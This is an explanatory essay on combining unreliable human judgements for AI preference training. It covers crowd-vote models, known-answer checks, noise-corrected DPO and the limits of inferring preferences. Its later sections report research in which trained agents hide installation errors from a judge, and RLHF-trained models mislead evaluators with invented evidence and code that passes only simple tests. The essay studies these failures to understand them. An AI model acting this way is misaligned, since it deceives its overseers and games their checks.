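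Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to identify the senses of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdworkers labelling each sentence. This cost less than half as much as the conventional approach with trained annotators. For most sentences the model assigned a very high probability to one sense, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. But the model assumes that crowdworkers make errors independently, so these probabilities can be too high when many of them share a misunderstanding.

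The votes also cannot be used to tell whether the model's answers are all correct or all reversed. The same votes would be equally probable if every true answer were reversed and every judge were wrong as often as the model estimates they are right. Starting from the majority's answers assumes that most judges are usually right. One judge who deliberately chooses the worse answer does little harm, since the model can learn to reverse those votes, but if most judges did this, the model would get the answers backwards.

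### Difficult items and pairwise choices

Dawid and Skene's model gives a judge the same error rates on easy and hard items. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model known as GLAD in 2009 that estimates both the ability of each judge and the difficulty of each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.2. The likelihood ratio of that judge's vote falls from 7.4 to 1.5. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) also allow for items that people can guess and items that separate good judges from poor ones especially sharply. They argue that Dawid and Skene's model misses these features of real ratings, which biases any model trained on the results.

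For preference data, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added judge quality to the ranking of items from pairwise choices. In their model, Crowd-BT, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability p that a sound judge prefers answer a, and each judge has a quality η:

P(judge chooses a) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

If p is 88%, a judge with η = 0.9 chooses a about 80% of the time. With η = 0.5 the choice is a coin toss, and with η = 0 the judge reverses every preference. When η is above 0.5, the formula gives the same probabilities as a judge who pays attention to a fraction 2η − 1 of the pairs and guesses on the rest, so η = 0.9 corresponds to guessing on one pair in five. Fitting η and the scores together makes the scores depend less on judges who often guess.

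### Questions with known answers

A more direct check is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary ones. Certainty matters because preferences legitimately differ. Suppose a judge answers 20 questions on which 60% of careful people prefer the first answer. A careful judge will choose it about 12 times and someone tossing a coin about 10 times, which is too close to tell them apart. If 98% of careful people prefer it, the expected counts are about 20 and 10. In an experiment with paid participants, Liu and colleagues found that such questions revealed the judges' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to pick a particular option.

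The required certainty also limits what the questions measure. Questions that almost every careful person answers correctly are easy, so they test attention more than expertise. The judge in the GLAD example would score 88% on the easier questions and 60% on the harder ones, and a developer who relied on the first figure would give the judge's verdicts on harder questions about five times too much weight. Small samples add further error. A judge who gets 80 out of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%, which corresponds to likelihood ratios of 2.6 to 7.3.

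Developers can also tie judges' pay to the results. One contract pays a base wage plus a bonus if the judge passes the test. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this contract with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. They calculate how far each falls short of the ideal case where the developer can see the judge's effort directly. With n checked answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1 / √(n log n) for the bonus contract and 1 / n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size for the bonus contract and to 25% for proportional pay. These rates are theoretical and assume that judges can adjust their effort in small steps and weigh it against pay.

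The same paper suggests monitoring judges by their self-consistency. Paying them for agreeing with the majority would be worse, because it would reward them for guessing what others will say, and their votes would no longer be independent.

### A test on preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to training language models. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), changes both the labels in a preference dataset and the weight of each pair. RGPO first converts every vote into "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", then runs the EM algorithm with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each judge. It gives each pair the most probable of the three labels and drops the pairs labelled as ties.

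The second stage measures how far the judges agree about each remaining pair. It ignores tie votes and gives each other vote a share in proportion to the judge's reliability, which is the average of the diagonal entries in the judge's matrix. It then computes the entropy H of the two shares, which is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. With s = 1 − H, the weight of a pair in training is

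weight = ½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and λ controls how quickly. The default is λ = 1, for which the formula gives weights between 0.50 and 0.88. With four equally reliable judges, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3-to-1 pair 0.59 and a 2-to-2 pair 0.50. A completely disputed pair therefore keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one. (An appendix mentions normalising the output to between 0 and 1, which probably just describes this formula.)

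The study used two datasets and considered only ratings of helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each with four votes, from 227 judges who include some domain experts. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but no judge identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the record as a proxy for the judge's identity. This gave them six "judges", each of which may combine votes from many people. The six differed in how they scored answers, but those differences could also arise if Nvidia had arranged the votes in some order before publishing them.

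RGPO labelled far more pairs as ties than a simple vote did. The share rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues then trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with and without RGPO. The results with DPO were:

| Judgements | Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama | 35.55% → 38.30% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
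| MultiPref | Qwen | 50.82% → 51.95% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 28.78% → 31.82% | 35.0% → 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | 44.34% → 46.42% | 74.8% → 76.9% |

These figures are the shares of comparisons the trained model won against older GPT-4 models, on 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2 and 500 harder ones in Arena-Hard. AI graders chose the winners, although the method is meant to recover what people prefer, and the study reports no test with new human judges.

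Across two datasets, two models, three training methods and three measures, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores. The study marks 15 of the increases as statistically significant. Ten of those came from SimPO, a relative of DPO that was unstable on these data, while only 5 of the 24 changes with the other two methods were significant. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised that to 26.1%, a large improvement but still below the model's score before it was trained on the judgements.

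Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels, and there is little evidence that carefully graded weights help. With Llama and DPO on MultiPref, the labels alone raised the length-adjusted score from 35.55% to 37.48%. The weights alone raised it only to 35.77%, and lowered the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 42.5%. The highest length-adjusted score, 39.08%, came from λ = 3, for which the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66. With s itself as the weight, so that a fully disputed pair counted for nothing, the model scored 35.54%, about the same as with ordinary DPO. This last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading the weights, because smaller weights also weaken training overall.

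The labels may help partly by removing disputed pairs. Dropping the extra ties left RGPO with 19% fewer MultiPref pairs than the ordinary method. This explains why each round of training took about 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues present as an advantage of their weighting. They compared RGPO with a version of DPO that left out votes whose judges had said they were unsure or guessing. That version scored 36.08%, but it removed only 4% of the votes. A fairer control would discard the same number of pairs as RGPO by a simple rule, such as dropping those with the closest votes. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain requires identifying the reliable judges.

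The weights have another weakness. Because each judge's share is relative to the others who voted on the same pair, four unanimous judges produce a weight of 0.88 whether their reliability is 0.4 or 0.9. In the four-judge example at the start of this section, RGPO's shares would be 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, although the labelling stage, like Bayes' theorem, would favour A. The weight thus measures how lopsided the vote was. It does not measure how likely the chosen label is to be correct, even though the EM algorithm has already calculated that probability. (Adjusting the training loss for known error rates is another approach, which belongs with training on noisy judgements.)

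### Doubting the judge without believing the opposite

Suppose a judge calls a comment toxic, but the developer has some doubts about the judge. In ordinary probability, lowering "toxic" from 95% to 80% means raising "harmless" from 5% to 20%, even though doubts about the judge are not evidence that the comment is harmless. In 1976 the statistician Glenn Shafer, building on work by Arthur Dempster, proposed a theory that separates doubt about a judgement from evidence against it. A developer can assign some weight to "toxic", some to "harmless", and some to "unknown", meaning that the evidence doesn't favor either.

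Discounting a judge in this theory means multiplying the verdict's weight by the probability that the judge is informative and moving the rest to "unknown". If that probability is 80%, a "toxic" verdict leaves 0.8 on "toxic", 0.2 on "unknown" and nothing on "harmless". This probability differs from the judge's accuracy, because an uninformative judge still gets half of all yes-or-no questions right by luck. A judge who is right 80% of the time is therefore informative only 60% of the time on this reading.

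The four-judge example shows the difference. The judge who is right 90% of the time puts 0.8 on A and 0.2 on "unknown". Each of the others puts 0.2 on B and 0.8 on "unknown". To combine two judges, Dempster's rule multiplies their weights, throws away the combinations in which one supports A and the other supports B, and rescales the remainder to add up to 1. The four verdicts then give:

| | A | B | Unknown |
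|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 0.73 | 0.27 | none |
| Dempster's rule | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The third column is most useful where ordinary probabilities look the same. One judge who always guesses leaves the probability of "toxic" at 50%, and so do ten good judges who split five to five. In Shafer's theory, all the weight is on "unknown" in the first case. In the second, if each judge is informative 60% of the time, only about 0.5% is on "unknown" and the rest is split evenly between the two labels. A developer should ask better judges in the first case. In the second, more votes are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, so the developer should look at the wording of the question or at differences between the judges.

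Discarding contradictions can produce absurd results. In an example from Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, while each gives a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule gives it a weight of 100%. If the developer first discounts each doctor by 10%, the tumour's weight falls to about 1% and the other two diagnoses get about 47% each. Discounting therefore helps prevent such results when confident judges disagree.

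Shafer's basic method discounts all of a judge's verdicts equally. Contextual discounting, which David Mercier, Benjamin Quost and Thierry Denœux developed, lets the discount depend on what is true. Suppose a judge is uninformative on 60% of harmless comments but only 10% of toxic ones. Her "toxic" verdict puts 0.4 on "toxic" and 0.6 on "unknown", since she could easily say that of a harmless comment. Her "harmless" verdict puts 0.9 on "harmless" and 0.1 on "unknown". As with the confusion matrix, the weight of a verdict depends on how reliable the judge is on each kind of comment, but contextual discounting assigns the remaining doubt to ignorance.

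The theory does not supply the discount rates, so a developer still has to get them from known-answer questions or from a model like Dawid and Skene's, and any mistake in them carries over to the result. Training also needs one number for each pair, so someone must decide what to do with the weight on "unknown". For training, the simplest choice is to leave out pairs where that weight is large. For an action that a person has to approve, it would usually be safer to ask another judge.

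### When the majority is wrong

Every method that infers reliability from agreement can treat a shared error as the truth. Suppose three laypeople and a pharmacist judge 100 statements about medicines. The laypeople share a misconception that makes them wrong about 30 statements, and the pharmacist is always right. The votes fit Dawid and Skene's model best if the laypeople have a reliability of 100% and the pharmacist 70%, the reverse of the facts. More statements of the same kind would only increase the model's statistical confidence in these wrong estimates. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a milder case in which annotators all tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names in a text, so their agreement overstated their accuracy.

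Known answers can correct this if they cover the misconception. A developer can supply the correct labels for, say, ten of the 30 disputed statements and let the EM algorithm estimate the rest. The laypeople would no longer appear infallible, and the pharmacist's dissent would gain weight. But someone, probably another pharmacist, would first have to know that these statements needed checking. Estimating reliability separately for each subject also helps, because a person who judges politeness well may know nothing about medicines.

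Judges with few votes cause a different problem. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) lists three or fewer labels per item among the hard cases for combining votes. With only two judges and a yes-or-no question, the votes supply three independent frequencies, but Dawid and Skene's model has five unknowns, so no amount of data can determine them all. A judge whose only three votes match the consensus may get a reliability of 100% and outvote everyone, while one who was unlucky three times may look useless. In MultiPref, the judges with scores below 0.4 were mostly people who had labelled very few pairs. RGPO's published formulas don't give new judges an imaginary track record, so it probably discounted some of them for being new rather than bad. Pooling would fix most of these problems.

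Huang and colleagues claim that their scores allow for the difficulty of the pairs each judge saw, but their model has no term for difficulty. A judge who receives the most ambiguous pairs will disagree with the consensus more often and tend to look less reliable. A model like GLAD can correct for this only if enough judges have rated the same items.

These methods are harder to defend when the minority disagrees without being mistaken. Suppose ten people rate 100 jokes. Seven of them find the 20 jokes about a certain religion harmless, and the three who belong to it find them offensive. All ten agree on the other 80. If the model assumes one true answer for each joke, it will rate the seven as 100% reliable and the three as 80% reliable. The developer then loses the minority's view on the jokes that concern them most. The three also get less weight on every other subject, even though they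 were as reliable as the others there.

Huang and colleagues reply that their hidden "true preference" is a statistical summary and does not require a single correct answer, but their formulas still treat every departure from it as an error by the judge. In one of their examples, two judges preferred one list of tips for keeping food warm and two preferred the other. RGPO picked a winner and gave the pair a low weight, although all four judges may have been reporting their tastes accurately. If a developer wants to estimate what share of people would prefer each list, these four judgements give an estimate of half, and weighting them by reliability can only distort it. Jury learning avoids this problem by letting the developer choose whose views to represent. Developers could also discount judges only for contradicting themselves or missing questions with known answers, so that unusual but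 consistent opinions keep their full weight.

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method called "surprisingly popular" voting, which can find a minority that is right without any track record. Each judge gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method picks the answer that is more popular than the judges predicted. Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is large and famous. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted.

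Suppose 60% of judges say yes and predict on average that 90% will agree with them, while the 40% who say no predict on average that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%, which leaves 14% for no. The actual 40% for no is far above the predicted 14%, so the method picks no, which is correct. A majority vote, or Dawid and Skene's method with judges who share this misconception, would pick yes.

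The method works because informed judges understand how the others go wrong, and it can fail if they don't. A pharmacist who assumes that everyone knows the correct dose won't predict laypeople's mistake, so the difference that identifies the right answer may disappear. The method can also favor a fringe belief. If everyone predicts that 1% of people think the Earth is flat and 3% of the judges say so, that belief counts as surprisingly popular. On a question of taste, a surprising result shows only that people misjudged one another's preferences.

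## Training on judgements with random and systematic errors

Once a developer has estimated how often its judges err, it can correct the labels before training, or keep the labels and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Changing the loss works well when errors are random. But judges often share errors, such as missing the same bug or trusting the same confident tone, and training can make an AI system produce more of whatever they miss.

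### Correcting for random flips

Suppose each recorded choice has the same probability e of being reversed, for instance by a misclick. Let L(a, b) be the ordinary loss on a record in which a was chosen over b. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this loss is −log of the model's probability that a beats b.

The developer wants a loss that it can compute from the recorded choice alone, but whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true choice. One candidate is a mixture, x × L(chosen, rejected) + y × L(rejected, chosen). The record is right with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the mixture averages

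[(1 − e)x + ey] × L(true order) + [(1 − e)y + ex] × L(reversed order)

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving for x and y gives the corrected loss:

((1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2e)

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived this loss for direct preference optimisation and called the method robust DPO. If e is 0.2, the two factors are 1.33 and −0.33. Suppose the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 90%. The loss is 0.105 on the true order and 2.303 on the reversed one. The corrected loss is then 1.33 × 0.105 − 0.33 × 2.303 = −0.627 for a correct record and 3.035 for a flipped one. Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the loss without any flips.

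An older remedy, label smoothing, uses a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus and omits the division:

(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) + e × L(rejected, chosen)

Applied to DPO, it goes by the name conservative DPO. To see how the methods differ, suppose that judges truly prefer answer a to answer b 90% of the time, and that 20% of the records are flipped. The records will then favour a 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time. With plenty of data on this pair, each loss leads to a different estimate:

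| Loss | Learned probability that a beats b | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed | 64% | 0.59 |
| Corrected | 90% | 2.20 |

All three still rank a above b. Random flips shrink preferences but don't reverse them as long as e is below 50%, so ordinary training tolerates considerable random noise. Smoothing shrinks preferences further, but it prevents any single record from pushing the model towards certainty, because the smoothed loss on that record starts to rise once the predicted probability passes 80%.

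The corrected loss has the opposite weakness. On a single record it falls without limit as the gap between the scores grows, so a model trained on one vote per pair could lower the loss by memorising the votes, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their guarantees by assuming that the scores are bounded.

A third approach builds the flips into the predicted probability, as the Crowd-BT formula does, with η equal to 1 − e. With enough data, training with this loss also arrives at 90%, because a 90% preference predicts a 74% share of the records. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless reject the loss as biased because its average differs from the clean loss. The loss on one record cannot exceed −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, so a few badly wrong records do little damage.

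No correction recovers the information that the flips destroyed. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, so the same guarantee requires 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. That is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

If the developer gives each judge a separate error rate, the correction also gives more weight to the votes of less reliable judges. The factors are 3 and −2 for a judge who errs 40% of the time, and 1.125 and −0.125 for one who errs 10% of the time. When the model is undecided about a pair, the worse judge's vote moves it four times as far. The corrected loss is still right on average, but the developer should multiply each judge's loss by a further weight, such as (1 − 2e)², to stop the least reliable judges from dominating.

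### Evidence from trained models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 Large, which had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the experimenters then reversed 40% of them at random in a set of 10,000 training pairs. They tried both DPO and the two-stage method with a separate reward model. The average sentiment scores after training were:

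| Method | No flips | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, smoothed | 40% flipped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO slightly worse but improved the two-stage method, so whether it helps depends on where in training the developer applies it. The ordinary loss did fairly well in both cases, considering that 40% of the records were wrong.

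A second test used dialogues from Anthropic's public dataset and assumed a flip rate of 10%. The corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

The first test was as favourable as possible, because the errors were random and the experimenters knew how many there were. The models were small, and Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, so neither result is good evidence of how much noise harms a large current model. The 2026 experiments with RGPO used real disagreements instead of planted errors, but their results were less clear.

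Outside such tests, the developer has to estimate e. A 74% split is equally consistent with a 90% preference and 20% flips, and with a 74% preference and no flips. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation, which means testing several values on data held back from training, but those data also contain flips unless someone has checked them.

Overestimating the flip rate e is risky. If a developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped when none are, a true preference of 75% becomes 92%. A true preference of 90% would have to become 117%, which is impossible, so the gap between the scores keeps growing until something else stops it. Questions with known answers give a better estimate of e, but mostly for easy questions.

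### When judges see only part of what happened

With a constant flip rate, judges err as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones. Research on learning from people more often uses the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(k × value). With two options, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in value multiplied by k. A judge with k = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large k almost always picks the better option. In between, mistakes are common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. Unlimited choices determine the value of every outcome, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect what the system should do, provided that the model is correct, k is known and judges see everything relevant.

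The Boltzmann model fails when people err consistently in one direction. Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two answers but would prefer the shorter one on reflection. The model assumes that people choose the worse option less than half the time, so it can fit this judge's choices only by scoring longer answers higher. More data of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty in these mistaken scores.

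Judges can also choose sensibly and still mislead the training process because they couldn't see what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the Boltzmann model but assume that judges compare expected values, based on what they believe happened. One of their examples is an agent that has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The judge sees only a log, and the agent can run the installation with error messages switched off. Here is a version with invented payoffs, in which installation succeeds half the time:

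| What happened | Real value | What the log shows | Value in the judge's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation failed, error visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
| No attempt | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

This judge thinks that an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, and so assigns it an expected value of −3. On average, installing openly is worth 1 and installing with hidden errors is worth 0, but the judge values them at 1 and 1.5, so training on the judge's choices favours hiding the errors. Training would favour the open installation instead if the judge thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

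In a second example, the agent must install NumPy, a Python package, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. When a simulated judge thought an empty log meant success only 10% of the time, the trained agent produced a long log that the judge would rather not have read. When the judge thought it meant success 90% of the time, the agent skipped the installation, because an empty log already looked like success.

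Lang and colleagues name two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the system makes outcomes look better than they are, which raises their apparent value. In overjustification, it corrects the judge's underestimates at the expense of real value, as with the long log. They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training on unlimited judgements produces a system that looks best but isn't, provided that each course of events always produces the same observation. The argument is short:

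1. For any system, apparent value minus real value equals the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate.
2. Compared with the best possible system, the trained one has a higher apparent value and a lower real value.
3. Its overestimate minus its underestimate must therefore be larger.
4. So either the overestimate has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has fallen, which is overjustification.

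The theorem classifies failures but does not show how common or serious they are. It applies to DPO as well as to training with a separate reward model.

Emmons explains in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan, that the definition of "deceptive" deliberately ignores the system's internal reasoning, so the word does not imply intent. A system can become deceptive through trial and error if training reinforces behaviour that gives judges false beliefs. Emmons compares overjustification to a child who carries a broom through the living room so that his parents will see him cleaning. Filan objects that a developer worried about hidden faults might welcome some of this extra information, even if it makes the present task less efficient. The objection is fair, because the payoffs in such examples usually cover only the task itself.

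### Modelling what the judge believed

If the developer knows what the judge saw and believed, it can treat each choice as a judgement about the events the judge had in mind. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four versions of the two installation examples. Standard training missed the best behaviour in all four. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

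The fourth case failed because of an ambiguity that more choices could not remove. A successful installation of CUDA leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the judge's choices depend only on the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each is. If the judge thinks them equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other would predict the same choices. A system trained on those values could learn to switch off error messages every time.

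A developer also can't realistically know a judge's beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs through a smaller set of features that matter to the judge. They discuss a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Judges watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. If the developer knows that these judges believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good and withhold the reward from a hand that only blocks the view.

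The calculation resembles solving simultaneous equations. Suppose the judge cares about two features, whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it scratches the table. The judge's choices imply that, compared with a clip in which the judge sees neither feature, a clip with only a grasp is worth 5 more and a clip with both is worth 2 more. A grasp is then worth 5 and a scratch −3. The developer can now score an episode in which the hand missed the ball and scratched the table, even if the judge misread the video. If no clip had appeared to contain a scratch, the developer could not infer from the choices what a scratch is worth. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the beliefs cover enough combinations of features to leave no such gaps.

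To do this exactly, the developer must know which features the judge cares about, which ones the judge believes are present, and which ones really are present. The last requirement is especially demanding, because a developer who can already tell whether the hand grasped the ball has less need of the judge. Lang and Forré therefore allow the developer to use a different belief model if it is complete and flexible enough to represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the judge's features in some form. Their work is theoretical, so we don't yet know whether these representations are rich enough.

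A simpler approach estimates how reliable the judge is on each question, without modelling the judge's beliefs. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a judge's feedback on a comparison is likely to match the judge's true preferences. In a setting where judges were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

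One such adjustment lets k in the Boltzmann model depend on the question, much as GLAD lets reliability depend on an item's difficulty. A developer might assign a high k to questions the judge can check and a low k to the rest, so that fluent but false answers to uncheckable questions do less harm. This still assumes the judge is right more often than not. If most judges believe a false answer, k would have to be negative.

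### What people want and how they err

All these methods rely on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could learn both a person's preferences and their errors from behaviour without such an assumption. They represent preferences as a reward function and call the process that turns it into behaviour a planner, which includes all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness.

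They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Take the judge who chose GPT-4's answer about South Africa's president, and suppose we could predict all of this judge's future choices perfectly. There would still be at least four explanations:

- The judge wants accurate answers and is fairly good at finding them.
- The judge wants inaccurate answers and is equally bad at finding them.
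- The judge wants to make exactly these choices and never errs.
- The judge wants nothing and would make these choices regardless.

These explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices can't distinguish between them. The first two have the same symmetry as Dawid and Skene's model, in which one cannot tell from the votes whether all the estimated answers are reversed. But an AI system that acted on the second explanation would try to give the judge false answers.

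Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any planner and reward function together generate the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The last two explanations in the list add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible.
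3. The second explanation is the first with two signs reversed, so the two are about equally simple.
4. A realistic account of a person's biases probably needs extra detail. For example, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language. The last is a conjecture, supported by the observations that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from errors.

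One objection to the conjecture is that if a person's brain contains something like values and a process for acting on them, the shortest description of the person's behaviour may already include both. The realistic explanation would then need little extra detail. But the other three explanations would still be about as simple, so we could not identify the right one by simplicity alone.

A related reply is that the same argument would also count against physics. Physicists explain observations with a pair of things, laws and initial conditions, and someone could always invent a strange pair that fits, yet physics makes progress. But physicists mostly need correct predictions, which all four explanations of the judge supply. The developer wants to know which reward to pursue in situations where the system will do things the judge has never done.

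Others doubt that people have a reward function in their heads. If they don't, there may be no single correct way to divide behaviour into preferences and errors, and the developer has to choose a standard, as it does when it decides what role its judges should play. More detailed data about the judge would not remove that choice. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the human brain would not help without a function that could read beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

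Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely infer what others want and often agree about it. They conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a few such assumptions might be enough for an AI system too. Developers already make some assumptions of this kind. When they test judges on questions with known answers, they assume that a wrong answer is an error and not an unusual preference. When they give more weight to verdicts judges reached slowly, they assume that reflection brings people closer to what they want. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither follows from the judges' choices. The problem is therefore smallest for factual questions, where other evidence can show that the judge was wrong, and largest for questions of taste and value.

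### Whether robustness to noise is reassuring

Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from data in which wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones, and the networks still did well. Some people take results like this as a reason not to worry much about mistakes by human judges.

High accuracy in the digit experiments depended on the correct label being more common than any particular wrong one. When the errors were concentrated on a single wrong label, making it as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Majority votes can fail in the same way. If a persuasive false answer fools each of 101 judges independently with a probability of 60%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

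A reward model trained on such votes would learn to predict the judges' mistakes along with their good judgements. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, asks why this should be disastrous, since a reward model that is wrong in some places might only reduce the value obtained in those places.

Pessimists reply that training does not sample answers at random. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of a system's possible answers so badly that each outscores every good answer. Picking one answer at random gives a bad one 1% of the time, but generating 100 and keeping the one with the highest score gives a bad one 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the hundred is overrated. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring answers, so it can turn a rare error into a common one.

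Optimists reply that the selection is limited. Language models acquire most of their abilities before they receive any human feedback, and a penalty limits how far later training moves them from the starting model. In another dialogue, *and all the shoggoths merely players*, the optimist compares learning good conduct from data to how the image generator Midjourney learned what good art looks like. The pessimist expects the learned function to behave strangely on some inputs.

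In a 2020 experiment on summarising text, Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened the penalty for departing from the starting model. The reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Moderate training on an imperfect reward model therefore improved the summaries, but too much made them worse. The researchers could see the decline only because people could still recognise a bad summary.

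Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of errors that are hard to recognise by applying ordinary RLHF to two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and another trained on votes from Arena. They rewarded the second model when its code passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

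New judges then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely changed, but the judges' verdicts did:

| Task and reward | Approval of outputs | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
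| Questions, Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training. Their approval also became weaker evidence. Even if they had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have been only 2.4 (1 / 0.41) before training and 1.5 (1 / 0.651) afterwards.

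Training produced behaviour that nobody had designed the rewards to encourage. The trained question-answering model more often defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' simple tests but failed on other inputs.

The time limits make the result less surprising. The judges had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take very roughly 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. They could not read a typical passage in full, so the experiment is close to the partial observation that Lang and colleagues describe. Judges with more time would probably have made fewer mistakes. The models were also far weaker than current ones, which could affect the result in either direction, because a stronger model gives more correct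 answers but may also argue better for wrong ones. The experiment supports the pessimists' claim that ordinary training can teach models to exploit predictable errors, but it does not show that the consequences would be catastrophic.

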